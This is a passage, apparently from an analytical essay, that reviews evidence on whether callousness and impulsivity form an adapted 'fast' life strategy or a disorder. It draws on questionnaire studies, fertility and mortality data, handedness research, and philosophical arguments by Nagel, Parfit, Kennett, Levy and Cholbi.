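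Some researchers make the overlap between callousness and a fast strategy part of the definition. The review *Early-Life Stressors, Personality Development, and Fast Life Strategies* proposes that the Dark Triad can, to some extent, be considered a set of indicators of a fast strategy. If callousness is one of those indicators, finding that callous people follow a fast strategy only restates the definition.

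A better test would relate callousness to haste using scales that do not share content. Some of the data in Czarna, Jonason and colleagues (2016), *The Dirty Dozen Scale*, come close. They gave 304 Polish students a translation of the Dirty Dozen, a Dark Triad questionnaire with only four statements for each trait. The psychopathy statements cover lack of remorse, callousness, indifference to morality and cynicism, but not impulsivity. Psychopathy scores correlated at −0.20 with conscientiousness, which includes self-discipline, and at 0.30 with interest in uncommitted sex. Correcting for the unreliability of both scales would strengthen the first correlation only to about −0.27.

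Callous students were a little less disciplined than others and somewhat more interested in brief relationships. These associations are far too weak to predict one trait reliably from the other. West and colleagues' Bulgarian study found similarly weak links between the parts of the checklist and the discounting of money.

### Machiavellianism and the callous planner

Psychologists usually describe Machiavellian people as cold and manipulative, like psychopaths, but strategic rather than reckless. If many people fit this description, callousness can easily occur without short-termism.

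The questionnaires distinguish Machiavellianism from psychopathy poorly. In Czarna and colleagues' sample, the Dirty Dozen's scales for the two traits correlated at 0.42, which is low enough for two distinct traits. But scores on the Mach-IV, the traditional 20-statement test of Machiavellianism, correlated slightly more strongly with the Dirty Dozen's psychopathy scale (0.50) than with its Machiavellianism scale (0.47). A traditional psychopathy scale correlated about equally with both Dirty Dozen scales, at 0.20 and 0.21. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the Dirty Dozen did not reliably distinguish the two traits.

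Jones and Paulhus, who designed a competing questionnaire, make the same criticism. They report that Dirty Dozen scales often correlate more strongly with an established measure of a different trait than with one of the trait they are meant to measure. They also found that people who scored high on the Dirty Dozen's Machiavellianism scale tended to focus on the short term, the opposite of what the theory predicts. This may be because the scale's four statements cover manipulation, exploitation, lying and flattery but not planning, so an impulsive liar could give the same answers as a patient one.

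Jonason and colleagues used Jones and Paulhus's questionnaire in six countries and did not find evidence of patient Machiavellians either. After controlling for psychopathy and narcissism, they found no association between Machiavellianism and either the Mini-K or concern for future consequences in any country. They suggest that Machiavellianism may be redundant with psychopathy, or that it has fast and slow components that cancel each other out. Jonason and Tost found that Machiavellianism was associated with low self-control in only one of their two studies.

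The lack of an association is still informative, because two accounts would predict one. If callousness led to haste, Machiavellian people should have been more shortsighted than others even after the adjustment, unless psychopathy scores had already captured all of their callousness. They should have been less shortsighted if they were mostly careful planners.

The evidence from conduct is slightly clearer than the evidence from self-description. Among the Polish students, fraud and theft correlated more strongly with Machiavellianism (0.29) than with psychopathy (0.17), a statistically significant difference. The two traits' correlations with violent crime did not differ reliably. Czarna and colleagues note that fraud takes more skill and deliberation than impulsive violence. But one of the questions about fraud and theft concerned hiding income from the tax office, which does not require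 much patience or callousness.

Some callous people plan ahead, but the available measures can't show how common they are. The measures also provide little evidence that Machiavellianism is a separate, patient version of psychopathy.

### Whether selection could join the traits within one species

Selection could still have favoured callousness and impulsivity together, even if the two are now only loosely associated. The fast-slow theory supports this possibility, because fast traits occur together in some species and slow traits in others. But Zietsch and Sidari argue that we should not expect the same pattern among individual people.

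They compare this to height. Humans are taller than rabbits because selection acted differently on their ancestors over many generations. But a man who is taller than his brother has the same ancestors, and is taller mainly because he happened to inherit more of the gene variants that increase height.

Humans and rabbits do not interbreed, so each species can keep a set of genes that work well together. Within a species, however, reproduction keeps shuffling gene combinations. Suppose that callous, impulsive people once had more children than people with only one of these traits, and the genes for both came to occur together. With random mating, the association between two genes on different chromosomes halves in every generation, and less than a thousandth of it remains after ten. Selection would have to keep rebuilding the combination. Zietsch and Sidari simulated this process and found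 that, when thousands of genes each have a tiny effect, even extreme selection for a combination produces only a weak correlation, which disappears once the selection stops.

Genes that affect both traits avoid this problem, since reshuffling genes can't separate the effects of a single gene. Zietsch and Sidari accept that such genes are common but offer a different explanation. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, and they often harm several traits at once. Traits may therefore occur together because they are all signs of poorer condition, just as poor physical and mental health go together without helping each other.

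Another possibility is that everyone inherits the ability to develop both traits in response to a harsh childhood. Zietsch and Sidari argue that twin research makes this unlikely. One study attributed 65 per cent of the variation in a general fast-slow factor to genes and none of it to the home that twins share. This is strong evidence against the claim that family conditions explain most differences between people, but weaker evidence against the claim that extreme conditions matter, because a sample of twins may include few dangerous homes.

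Studies of other animals also give little support to a fast-slow continuum within species. Zietsch and Sidari cite a meta-analysis in which traits that should have gone together had an average correlation of 0.06, and of 0.02 in vertebrates. They also complain that researchers studying humans sometimes decide which traits are fast after seeing the results. For example, anxiety should be a slow trait because anxious people are cautious, but some researchers counted it as fast after finding that it correlated with supposedly fast traits.

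In reply, Del Giudice (2020) accepts in *Rethinking the Fast-Slow Continuum of Individual Differences* that a pattern among species need not hold among individuals. He calls the assumption that it does an "ecological gambit", a working hypothesis that may fail in any particular case. He thinks it is reasonable here because individuals face the same trade-offs as species. A person who delays having children can often invest more in each, so late reproduction and careful parenting should tend to go together among individuals too.

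Del Giudice also describes how selection could preserve both fast and slow individuals. Those who breed quickly do best when a population is sparse, and those who can compete for scarce resources do best when it is crowded, so neither type takes over if the population keeps growing and shrinking. Jonathan Wright and colleagues proposed this idea in 2019, but without a mathematical model. Zietsch and Sidari doubt that it applies to humans, because this kind of selection should preserve common gene variants, whereas rare variants seem to account for a disproportionate share of human differences.

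Del Giudice replies that researchers in the animal studies applied a tentative list of fast and slow behaviours to one species after another, usually without checking what each behaviour did for the animal. Exploring, for example, can be a way of taking risks or of looking out for danger. This is a fair explanation for some of the failures, but it makes the theory harder to test unless researchers establish what a behaviour does before they look at its correlations. Del Giudice agrees that researchers need to check supposedly fast traits against tangible outcomes, such as the age at which people have children.

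His defence is most convincing for traits such as age at first birth, where the trade-offs are clear, but it does not extend easily to callousness. He notes that the competitive traits favoured in crowded conditions may include aggression in some cases and cooperation in others. A slow strategist could then be ruthless, so the theory would give no general reason to expect callous people to be impulsive.

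The human data therefore support only a loose link between callousness and short-termism. The two traits occur together more often than chance would predict, and the first step of the argument about artificial agents requires no more than that from the correlations. But there is little evidence so far that natural selection joined them. Psychopathy scores that add the two traits together make the link look closer than it is.

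## Whether the package is an adaptation or a disorder

Callousness and impulsivity are only weakly correlated, but the link still needs explaining. Selection may have favoured the combination, or both traits may come from something going wrong in the brain. If selection favoured it, people with psychopathic traits should have had more surviving children than others in the conditions where the traits evolved. They should also have tended to avoid harming their relatives, who share many of their genes, and their brains should show no signs of disturbed development.

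### Whether psychopathic people have more children

Međedović and Hromatko (2025), in *Adaptiveness of dark personalities*, analysed an online survey of 690 Croatian adults aged 21 to 66, who had 1.36 children on average. The participants answered seven questions on each of four traits: psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism (enjoying other people's pain). The researchers adjusted for the other traits and for sex, age, education, social status and the size of the place where people lived. Each additional point on the five-point psychopathy scale then predicted about 19 per cent more children (coefficient 0.17), and each additional point of sadism predicted about 16 per cent fewer (−0.18). People with more psychopathic traits also had their first child earlier, by about eight months per standard deviation. Neither association differed reliably between men and women.

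The result for psychopathy is fragile, with a margin of error running from about 1 to 39 per cent more children per point. Without the adjustment, psychopathy was unrelated to the number of children or to the age at first birth, with correlations of −0.01 for both. Controlling for age and sex may explain part of the change, but the overlap with sadism also contributes. Psychopathy and sadism correlated at 0.55, so a person one standard deviation above average on psychopathy is typically about half a standard deviation above average on sadism. Per standard deviation, the coefficients are about 0.11 for psychopathy and −0.11 for sadism. The accompanying sadism offsets more than half of psychopathy's association with having more children, and the narcissism and Machiavellianism that usually come with psychopathy offset about two thirds of the rest. If the traits also share genes, psychopathy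 would hardly spread in such a population.

The survey combines its seven psychopathy questions into one score, so it can't show whether callous or reckless people had the extra children. Studies that separate the traits mostly link having more children to Factor 1, which covers interpersonal and affective traits. In a study of male convicts by Međedović and colleagues, reviewed by Ene and colleagues, interpersonal traits such as manipulativeness predicted more children. Among men with affective traits such as callousness, those whose parents had abused drugs or alcohol had more children than those whose parents had not.

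Testing the theory that harsh childhoods make callousness useful requires comparing callous and caring men from equally harsh homes. Jurjako's account of the findings in *Is psychopathy a harmful dysfunction?* comes closer to this comparison. He reports that men with more interpersonal and affective psychopathic traits had more children, especially if their childhoods were harsh.

Results from other samples conflict. Neumann and colleagues studied women in many countries and found that those with more psychopathic traits had more children. Međedović and Petrović also found a positive association. In one of Međedović's community samples, only the interpersonal traits predicted more children. Carter and colleagues found a negative association, and Međedović and Hromatko list a study of prisoners among those that found no association. Ene and colleagues suggest that some of the disagreement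 arises because researchers studied different groups, such as men or women, or people who had or had not finished having children.

Population registers avoid the problem of small samples. *Criminal offending as part of an alternative reproductive strategy* (Yao, Långström and colleagues, 2014) used data on the whole Swedish population to investigate evolutionary explanations of crime. But convictions are a poor measure of psychopathy. *Mortality in offspring with parental criminal convictions* (Berg, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues, 2026) followed 4.2 million Swedish children, of whom 30 per cent had a father with convictions for non-violent offences only and another 8 per cent had a father with a violent conviction. Very few of these fathers can have been psychopaths. Convictions also reflect the antisocial conduct in Factor 2 more than callousness, so even if offenders had far more children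 than other people, that would not show that callous people reproduce more.

### Why present-day families are a weak guide to the past

Many studies measure sexual behavior and desires rather than the number of children. They find that psychopathic people tend to have more sexual partners, first have sex at a younger age and have a stronger desire for brief relationships. But a man with ten partners who all use contraception may have fewer children than a man with one wife.

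Counting children too early also favours people who start young. Suppose one woman has two children by 25 and then stops, and another has her two at 35 and 38. A survey of both at 30 would record two children for the first and none for the second, though both end up with two. Adjusting for age doesn't help, because the women are the same age. The Croatian sample included people in their twenties and thirties, so part of the apparent advantage of psychopathy could be temporary. Men may also have children they don't know about or don't report, which seems especially likely for men who move quickly between partners.

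Data on completed family size in a modern country would still be weak evidence about ancestral families. Humans evolved mostly as hunter-gatherers, often in camps of 30 or 40 people who shared food and helped raise one another's children. Such groups tend to ostracise people who don't cooperate. Among the BaYaka of Congo, people with larger social networks weigh more for their height and have more children. Ene and colleagues therefore expect psychopathic traits to reduce reproductive success among hunter-gatherers, but they found no study that measured psychopathy in a small-scale society.

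The closest thing to evidence is an anecdote that Jurjako takes from the psychologist David Cooke. Some Inuit had a word, *kunlangeta*, for a man who repeatedly lies, cheats and steals, and who takes sexual advantage of women while the other men are away hunting. Other men would invite him to hunt and push him off the ice when nobody was looking. Jurjako argues that such a man could still have fathered several children before anyone killed him. That is possible, but nobody recorded how many children these men had, and the mothers would have had to raise them without the father's help.

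Surveys are also too small to detect the differences that selection can act on. A trait that reduced the number of children by 1 per cent in each generation would put its carriers at a large disadvantage over a hundred generations, since 0.99^100 is about 0.37. But in a population like the Croatian one, researchers would need roughly 55,000 people to have a good chance of detecting a 1 per cent difference per standard deviation. A null result in a sample of several hundred is therefore compatible with selection for psychopathy, selection against it, or neither.

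### Early deaths and neglected children

Having more children does not increase fitness if enough of them die. According to Ene and colleagues, people with more psychopathic traits have worse health and die earlier, and their children are more likely to fall ill or die. The lifestyle and antisocial traits account for most of these problems, probably because reckless people have more accidents and take poor care of themselves.

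Psychopathic parents also tend to invest less in their children, according to both their own reports and their children's ratings. They may also be less willing to support their children financially, and are more likely to choose partners who take little interest in parenting. In one of Međedović's community samples, people with harsh childhoods tended to have shorter relationships and put less effort into parenting, especially if they had little empathy. Callousness therefore seems to harm children too, although a child may do well if the other parent or a grandmother makes up for the neglect.

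Swedish register data show how large such harms to children can be, though for convicted parents rather than psychopathic ones. After adjusting for the parents' education, immigration status and other differences, Berg and colleagues found that children of convicted parents had an 11 to 39 per cent higher risk of death in infancy than other children, and a 12 to 78 per cent higher risk between the ages of 10 and 19. The increase varied with the parent and the offence, and was generally greater if the mother had the conviction or the offence was violent. Accidents accounted for some of the largest differences.

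These differences are tiny in absolute terms. About 62 in 10,000 children of parents without convictions died before turning 20 or before the study ended, compared with about 85 in 10,000 children who had at least one parent with a violent conviction. In modern Sweden, a violent offender who had 1 per cent more children than other people would still have more surviving children.

Where child mortality is high, the same relative increase in risk reduces a parent's number of surviving children much more. Suppose 40 per cent of children normally died before adulthood, and a violent parent increased this by a quarter, to 50 per cent. That parent would need 20 per cent more births to have as many surviving children as other parents. Modern data may therefore make a careless parent look far more successful than he would have been in ancestral conditions.

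The fertility and mortality findings give little support to the idea that callousness and short-termism were adaptive together. The limited evidence linking psychopathic traits to having more children mostly concerns interpersonal and affective traits, while the evidence linking them to early death mostly concerns lifestyle and antisocial traits. These findings suggest that a callous person who was not reckless would reproduce most successfully, so selection would tend to separate callousness from recklessness.

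But averages for each trait can hide a benefit from the combination. Suppose callous people have 2.4 children if they are hasty and 2.15 if they are patient, and caring people have 1.8 if they are hasty and 2.05 if they are patient. If callous and caring people are equally common, hasty people and patient people both average 2.1 children, so haste seems to make no difference. Yet callousness adds 0.6 children for hasty people and only 0.1 for patient ones. Researchers would have to compare all four groups to find such an effect, and the studies of psychopathy and family size have not done so.

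### Whether psychopaths spare their relatives

A person's genes can also spread through relatives, because a full sibling, parent or child shares half of the genes that vary between people. Biologists therefore calculate inclusive fitness, which adds the effects of an action on the actor's own reproduction (d) to its effects on relatives' reproduction (i), weighted by how closely related they are. Selection favours the action if

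d + i > 0

Suppose a theft allows the thief to raise 0.3 more children but leaves his victim with 0.8 fewer. If the victim is a stranger, the total is 0.3 and selection favours the theft. If the victim is the thief's brother, the loss is weighted by their relatedness of 0.5, so the total is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.8, or −0.1, and selection works against the theft. An exploiter shaped by selection should therefore choose victims outside his family.

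To test this, Krupp, Sewall and colleagues (2012) used the files of 289 violent men whom a Canadian mental health centre had evaluated. *Nepotistic Patterns of Violent Psychopathy* compared each man's score on Hare's checklist with how closely he was related to the victim of the offence that had brought him there. The victim was a parent, child or full sibling in 32 cases, a more distant relative in nine, and a non-relative in the other 248. Spouses and stepchildren counted as non-relatives. Men with higher scores tended to be less closely related to their victims, although the score explained little of the variation between cases.

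Psychopathic men were less likely to have been living with relatives, so they may simply have had fewer relatives within reach. When the researchers removed the 49 men who had lived with relatives, the association weakened and was no longer statistically significant. They also considered whether an aversion to incest could explain the result, because psychopathic men had committed more sexual assaults, but the association remained when they removed all 53 sexual assaults.

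This is weak evidence of nepotism, because the study can show only how each man was related to his victim, not how often psychopathic men attack relatives. Suppose 100 psychopathic men commit 200 assaults, ten of them on relatives, and 100 other men commit 20 assaults, four of them on relatives. Relatives make up 5 per cent of the psychopathic men's victims and 20 per cent of the other men's, but the psychopathic men have still attacked two and a half times as many relatives. The loss of inclusive fitness depends on the number of relatives attacked.

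The way the men were selected may also have distorted the comparison. Krupp and colleagues note that people are more likely to regard an offender as mentally disordered if he harmed a relative. A man with few psychopathic traits may therefore have been more likely to reach the centre if he had attacked a relative rather than a stranger. That alone could make relatives more common among the victims of the less psychopathic men.

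Leedom and Hartoonian Almas (2012), in *Is psychopathy a disorder or an adaptation?*, objected that psychopathic people can damage their families without violence. In surveys and memoirs, wives and adult children of psychopathic men describe financial exploitation and emotional abuse, and some children report that their fathers encouraged them to break the law. Leedom and Hartoonian Almas acknowledge that these accounts can't show how common such harm is, because people with bad experiences are the most likely to come forward. They also suggest that less psychopathic relatives help psychopathic ones survive. This help could let psychopathic genes persist without making their carriers any better at reproducing.

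In their reply, *Psychopathy, adaptation, and disorder* (2013), Krupp, Sewall and colleagues accepted that the total harm to relatives might be substantial. They argued that nepotism can mean sparing relatives from harm as well as helping them, and that violence is worth studying because it has large effects on fitness. This answers the complaint that the psychopathic men gave their families no help, but it does not show that their families were better off than other offenders' families.

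### Handedness as a sign of disturbed development

Infections, malnutrition or lack of oxygen around birth can disturb brain development. Such problems are more common among people with schizophrenia and some other serious disorders. Researchers seldom have full medical histories for adults, so they look for outward signs that something went wrong.

One possible sign is not being right-handed. About 10.6 per cent of people are left-handed, and neither genes nor shared upbringing explains much of the variation in handedness. Left-handed and mixed-handed people are somewhat more likely to have had a low birth weight or a difficult birth. Most are healthy, so the sign is useful only for comparing large groups. The odds of not being right-handed are about 1.55 times as high in patients with schizophrenia as in healthy people. If 10 per cent of healthy people were not right-handed, about 15 per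 cent of patients would not be.

*Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?* (Pullman, Refaie and colleagues, 2021) pooled 16 comparisons of handedness covering 1,818 people. It reports differences as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. A positive d means that psychopathic people were less often right-handed. For comparison, d is 0.24 between patients with schizophrenia and healthy people.

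| Comparison | People | d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and low scorers in the community | 757 | 0.01 | −0.24 to 0.26 |
| Psychopathic and other offenders | 966 | 0.09 | −0.05 to 0.23 |
| Psychopathic and other psychiatric patients | 95 | −0.10 | −0.80 to 0.61 |

The first d would be 0.14 if Pullman and colleagues had not reduced the weight of one large study. They conclude that the results fail to support the disorder model and partly support the adaptive one. But the interval for the community samples includes a difference as large as the one for schizophrenia. Reliably detecting a rise from 10 to 15 per cent would take about 700 people in each group, almost as many as in all the community samples combined.

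The offender samples are larger, but if anything their result favours the disorder model. Persistent offenders are less often right-handed than other people, and many have mental disorders. Pullman and colleagues therefore expected psychopathic offenders to be right-handed more often than other offenders if psychopathy is an adaptation, and equally often if it is a disorder. They found no reliable difference.

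The two factors may relate to handedness in opposite directions. Among offenders, high scorers on Factor 2 were less often right-handed (d of 0.16), and high scorers on Factor 1 were more often right-handed (d of −0.27), but both intervals just include zero. The Factor 1 result depends on leaving out one study as an outlier, and that study supplied 420 of the 626 men. With it included, d is 0.10, in the other direction. Handedness is therefore very weak evidence of disturbed development in reckless, antisocial people, and it provides very little information about callous ones.

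Other signs fit the adaptive account better. A study by Lalumière and colleagues (2001) found that offenders with higher psychopathy scores had had fewer problems around birth. They were also more symmetrical in features that normally match, such as the two ears. Asymmetry in these features is another sign of disturbed development. Psychopathic offenders were about as symmetrical as men who had committed no crimes, while other offenders were less symmetrical. These findings count against the idea that birth injuries or similar accidents commonly cause psychopathy. They don't rule out a disorder with some other cause, such as a few genes with specific effects or severe neglect after birth.

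### Harm and dysfunction

Both sides of the dispute over whether psychopathy is a disorder mostly use Jerome Wakefield's definition of a disorder as a "harmful dysfunction". The condition must harm the person by the standards of their culture, and it must result from the failure of some internal mechanism to do what natural selection favoured it for. For example, selection favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because they make a beating sound, so a silent heart that pumped well would not be dysfunctional.

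The philosophers Thomas Nadelhoffer and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argue that psychopathy is a disorder on this and every other plausible definition. As Jurjako recounts, they think it clearly meets the harm condition, since psychopaths spend much of their lives in prison and lack normal relationships. Whether psychopathy is a disorder matters in law, because courts tend to punish psychopathic offenders more severely, but a mental disorder could be a reason to hold them less responsible.

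Jurjako notes that psychopathic people rarely suffer from their condition or want treatment, but he accepts for the sake of argument that it harms them. He disputes that it involves a dysfunction. Nadelhoffer and Sinnott-Armstrong point to the amygdala, a brain region involved in responding to threats, which is often less active in psychopathic people. They say this reduced activity is a dysfunction even if it leads to more children, because people who ignore danger die younger.

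Jurjako replies that a shorter life is not in itself a sign of dysfunction, because selection often favours reproduction even when it reduces survival. Boys in puberty die at about three times the rate of girls, perhaps partly because testosterone encourages risk-taking, but being male is not considered a disease. He adds that psychopathic people's amygdalas respond normally to threats when an experimenter directs their attention to them. The mechanism may therefore be intact but respond under different conditions.

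The comparison with testosterone shows that a dangerous trait can be an adaptation. To show that psychopathy is one, Jurjako needs evidence that selection preserved the weak response because of its effects. He relies largely on the fertility studies for this. Normal activity under instruction is not decisive either, because a response that should occur unprompted may still be dysfunctional if it occurs only when prompted.

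Another philosopher, Dominic Murphy, suggests that impulsivity and a lack of long-term plans may result from faulty processing in the frontal lobes, and he doubts that selection would preserve a strategy that depends on such a fault. Jurjako answers with the life-history argument for taking early gains where life is short. But that argument doesn't show that acting without thinking is adaptive, since someone in a dangerous place has as much reason as anyone to notice that the man he is about to hit has a knife.

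Krupp and colleagues defend the adaptive view with the more general argument that a difference is not a dysfunction. The brains of English speakers must differ from those of French speakers, but neither group is ill. Even the apparent loss of a vital function can be useful, as in worker ants, which don't reproduce but spread their genes by raising siblings. Krupp and colleagues therefore ask for evidence of injury, disturbed development or reduced inclusive fitness.

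Leedom and Hartoonian Almas think there is already evidence that psychopathy is a disorder. Other people's fear and distress normally inhibit aggression, but this mechanism seems to fail in psychopathic people, as does the tendency to look after others. They also cite links between psychopathy and "psychoticism", a personality trait that the psychologist Hans Eysenck thought predisposed people to psychosis. Krupp and colleagues answer that Eysenck's trait consists mostly of aggression, impulsivity and lack of empathy, so its link with psychopathy is unsurprising and isn't evidence of a link between psychopathy and psychosis.

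That reply works for psychoticism, but the failure to respond to distress is harder to dismiss. If selection gave humans a mechanism that stops them from hurting each other, a person in whom it doesn't work has a dysfunction unless selection also favoured switching it off. Wakefield agrees that psychopaths would not be disordered if they turned out to be adapted to a niche, though he calls this an "unlikely event". The definition therefore can't settle which account is right without evidence on whether callous and impulsive people left more descendants than others.

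### By-products

A trait can also persist as a by-product of another trait, without being useful or a malfunction itself. Biologists call such a by-product a spandrel, after the roughly triangular spaces that inevitably form when a dome is set on arches. Leedom and Hartoonian Almas suggest that selection favoured the drive for dominance, and perhaps for sexual partners, because ambitious people had more children. In their view, psychopathy is an occasional side effect that occurs when ambition develops abnormally.

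Krupp and colleagues point out that a spandrel has no function and so can't be dysfunctional. To show a disorder, Leedom and Hartoonian Almas would have to find a fault in the underlying drive for dominance. This is correct, but it also weakens the adaptive account, because if psychopathy is a spandrel of healthy ambition, it can pass the test of undisturbed development even if selection never favoured it.

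Pullman and colleagues, who favour the adaptive view, also accept that the most psychopathic people may well be disordered even if moderate traits were useful, just as a bone can be too dense. They test the average effect of psychopathy across people, most of whom have few psychopathic traits. A modest advantage for slightly callous people would not explain why some people are both extremely callous and extremely impulsive.

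The harmful mutations that Zietsch and Sidari discuss could explain the combination more directly if people who carry more of them have both less concern for others and less self-control. Selection would keep removing these mutations, but new ones would keep appearing, so psychopathy could persist without ever being useful.

This account predicts poor health, signs of disturbed development and fewer children. Factor 2 fits the prediction about health well and the one about development weakly. Factor 1 fits less well. According to Ene and colleagues, interpersonal and affective traits go with higher intelligence and better planning and self-control than the reckless traits do, and may protect against some other mental disorders. The Swedish data also fit poorly with general genetic damage. Berg and colleagues found no excess of infant deaths from congenital malformations or tumours among the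 children of convicted parents. The excess infant deaths came from infections, accidents, homicide and other external causes, which have more to do with how adults behave. But mutations that affected only the brain need not cause malformations, and a conviction is a very rough indicator of a person's genes.

A simpler possibility is general disinhibition, or weak control over impulses of every kind. A disinhibited man spends his wages at once and hits people when he is angry. He may regret both later, but someone who sees only his conduct could think him callous. This mistake would make callousness and short-termism appear together in criminal records and in any questionnaire that infers callousness from harmful acts. Disinhibition would not explain a man who coolly plans a fraud and feels nothing for his victims. Whether a deeper fault could weaken both concern for others and concern for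 one's own future is a separate question about mechanism.

The package may also cover two different kinds of people. Pullman and colleagues describe a theory by Lalumière and colleagues that separates psychopaths from "life-course-persistent" offenders. Like Mealey's secondary sociopaths, these offenders come from deprived homes and do poorly when they compete honestly, but they also show signs of disturbed development. On this theory, psychopaths are healthy and exploit others when it benefits them. Both groups can still score high on Factor 2, because both are often in trouble with the law.

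If a sample combines damaged offenders with healthy exploiters, the first group will account for much of the impulsivity and early death, and the second for much of the charm and callousness. The average could then look like a single strategy with costs and benefits, although few people in the sample would be following it. Since psychopathic traits form a continuum, the two groups can't be sharply distinct types, but people could still differ in how much adaptation and disorder each contribute to their traits. To test this, researchers would need to measure callousness, impulsivity, signs of disturbed development and completed family size in the same people.

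## Whether caring about others and about one's own future share a mechanism

Most people care more about their own pain next year than about a stranger's pain today, although at the moment they feel neither. Perhaps a single capacity makes both kinds of pain matter to them. Someone who lacked it would neglect other people and his own future alike, so callousness and short-termism would occur together even if selection had never favoured the combination. This explanation can take three forms:

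- **Shared tissue:** in humans, concern for others and concern for one's own future depend on the same parts of the brain.
- **Shared computation:** the brain performs the same operation in both cases, such as working out what something is worth from a viewpoint other than one's own present one.
- **Necessity:** no agent of any kind could have one concern without the other.

The claim that caring about one's own future requires caring about others is the hardest to establish, and it is the only one that would rule out every patient agent that doesn't care about others. If the two kinds of caring share a computation, that would matter only for agents that value things the way humans do.

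### Nagel's parallel between prudence and altruism

The philosopher Thomas Nagel (1970) argued in *The possibility of altruism* that altruism is a requirement of reason and does not depend on sympathy. He modelled his argument on prudence. A man who knows that he will have toothache next week has a reason to call the dentist today, although nothing hurts yet. Nagel held that ignoring the pain because it lies in the future would be a failure of reason, because the man would be treating the present as special when it is only one time among others. He thought the same kind of failure occurs when someone ignores another person's toothache because it isn't their own, since they are treating themselves as special when they are only one person among many.

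The philosopher Derek Parfit drew a similar parallel, which *Incompletely relative rationality* (2005) recounts. He imagined a man called Proximus, who cares less about a benefit or harm the further away in time it is. Warning Proximus that he will regret this bias doesn't work, because he will at most regret the bias he had long ago, never the one he is acting on. Parfit thought the best argument for prudence was that the timing of an event makes no difference to its quality. But neither does who it happens to, so the argument also supports altruism. An egoist who saves for his old age can't use this argument against Proximus without undermining his own indifference to others.

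The egoist can reply that he will be in the dentist's chair next week, but he will never feel the stranger's pain. Powell, in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism*, argues that Nagel's argument fails and that any argument of its kind must fail. Nagel later gave up the claim that acceptable reasons can't refer to the person who acts on them.

Even if Nagel's argument for a parallel between prudence and altruism succeeds, it shows only that a prudent egoist is unreasonable, and people can be unreasonable. A man can save carefully for retirement, care about nobody, and feel no conflict between the two. The parallel therefore doesn't predict that callous people will be imprudent. That prediction requires that concern for others and concern for one's own future depend on a shared psychological capacity.

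### Psychopaths' practical reason

Philosophers have proposed several capacities that could underlie concern both for others and for one's own future. Watson (2013), in *Psychopathic Agency and Prudential Deficits*, observes that psychopaths seem as careless about their own interests as about other people's, and explores the idea that they cannot step back from their impulses. Someone who never asks whether an impulse is worth acting on will not consider the harm to his victim or the prison sentence he risks.

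Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, defends the view that morality depends on reason against the objection that psychopaths reason well but behave immorally. As Wonderly explains in *Psychopathy, agency, and practical reason*, Kennett disputes that psychopaths reason well and considers them rational over short periods at best. On this account, they take up and abandon ambitions within a day, and often choose means out of all proportion to their aims. One man Hare describes was on his way to a party and wanted to buy beer, but had forgotten his wallet. Instead of walking home for it, he robbed a petrol station and seriously injured the attendant.

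Kennett and Steve Matthews come close to claiming that the link is necessary. They argue that the capacities people need to hold a life together over time are the same ones that make them responsive to moral claims, so a rational agent without morality probably doesn't exist. They rely partly on studies showing that children begin to reflect on their desires and control themselves at around the age when they learn to tell moral rules from conventions. Children that age understand, for example, that hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it, whereas wearing pyjamas to school is wrong only because of a rule.

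Similar timing is weak evidence of a shared capacity, since children also learn to walk and talk at around the same age. The test also measures whether a child recognises moral rules, which is different from caring about the people those rules protect. Wonderly notes that psychopaths do fairly well on a modified version of the test.

In *Moral unreason*, Maibom (2005) also argues that psychopaths' practical reason is impaired. According to Wonderly, Maibom points to psychopaths' problems with attention, their inflated ideas of their own abilities, and their failure to change course when an action starts to have bad results. Poor attention could contribute both to their disregard for others and to their disregard for their own future. For example, a robber who sees only the money in the till may miss both the attendant's fear and the security camera.

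Marko Jurjako and Luca Malatesti interpret the experiments on learning differently. They think psychopaths often fail to notice information about how to reach their goals, but can still act sensibly on what they do notice. If they are right, an uncaring person who noticed such information normally would have no special difficulty pursuing his own later interests.

### Imagining one's own future

*Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2014) emphasises mental time travel, the ability to relive past events and imagine future ones from the inside. Someone who vividly imagines finishing a project can feel some of the satisfaction in advance, which may help them resist immediate temptations. Levy believes many psychopaths are bad at mental time travel. One prisoner said he was planning careers in cooking, surgery, aviation and architecture, though he was qualified for none.

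Levy uses this deficit to explain some of psychopaths' callousness. He argues that harming people is worse than harming most animals because it interferes with people's plans for their lives. A psychopath who can't picture his own life as a whole won't fully understand what he is taking from somebody else. Levy cites a murderer who said that his victim had "learned a hard lesson about life", and a man who robbed elderly women and thought they had got their money's worth from his attentions.

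But these men may have understood the harm and not cared, or they may have been making excuses. A swindler who courts a lonely widow has to understand her hopes for the future to exploit them.

Some of the evidence for poor mental time travel is also indirect. Psychopaths remember emotional material less well than other people, but Levy accepts that this may be because the material moves them less. He also cites a study in which people who felt trapped in the present had poorer memories of their own lives and a more callous, manipulative style, but the study did not focus on psychopaths.

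In *Empathy and Psychopaths' Inability to Grieve*, Cholbi (2023) proposes a single deficit more directly. Clinicians have long observed that psychopaths seldom grieve. Cholbi thinks indifference to others can't fully explain this, because a selfish man could still mourn a mother who had supported him. He proposes that psychopaths lack "exogenous empathy", the capacity to engage emotionally with any self except one's present self. On this account, a psychopath knows that other people exist and that he will be older one day, but he gives little weight to those people or to his future self.

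Cholbi mentions that people with damaged memory for personal events seem able to respond morally to hypothetical situations, and that autistic people often have difficulty with mental time travel yet feel empathy and grieve. Concern for others therefore doesn't seem to require a normal ability to imagine one's own future, which weakens Levy's explanation of callousness. This is less of a problem for Cholbi's own theory, because he leaves open whether psychopaths can't imagine the future or don't care about it. He suspects that each problem makes the other worse.

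Experiments on pain are harder for Cholbi's theory to explain. He reports that psychopaths show distress when they imagine another person's pain as their own, but not when they imagine it as the other person's. If they couldn't engage with any self except the present one, imagining themselves in pain they aren't feeling shouldn't distress them either. Cholbi could answer that people who can imagine this when an experimenter asks them to may not do it unprompted when they are about to commit a crime.

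### Callous people who plan

If a single deficit caused both callousness and imprudence, very callous people should seldom plan well. Levy accepts that some psychopaths, the "snakes in suits" of Paul Babiak and Hare's book, seem to pursue plans successfully. He therefore says that the deficit may be limited to lower-functioning psychopaths, although he thinks the others may have it and compensate for it. One of Cleckley's cases, which Cholbi uses as an example of missing grief, also involved preparation. A young man used a bomb to kill his mother and everyone else on her plane, and felt no sorrow.

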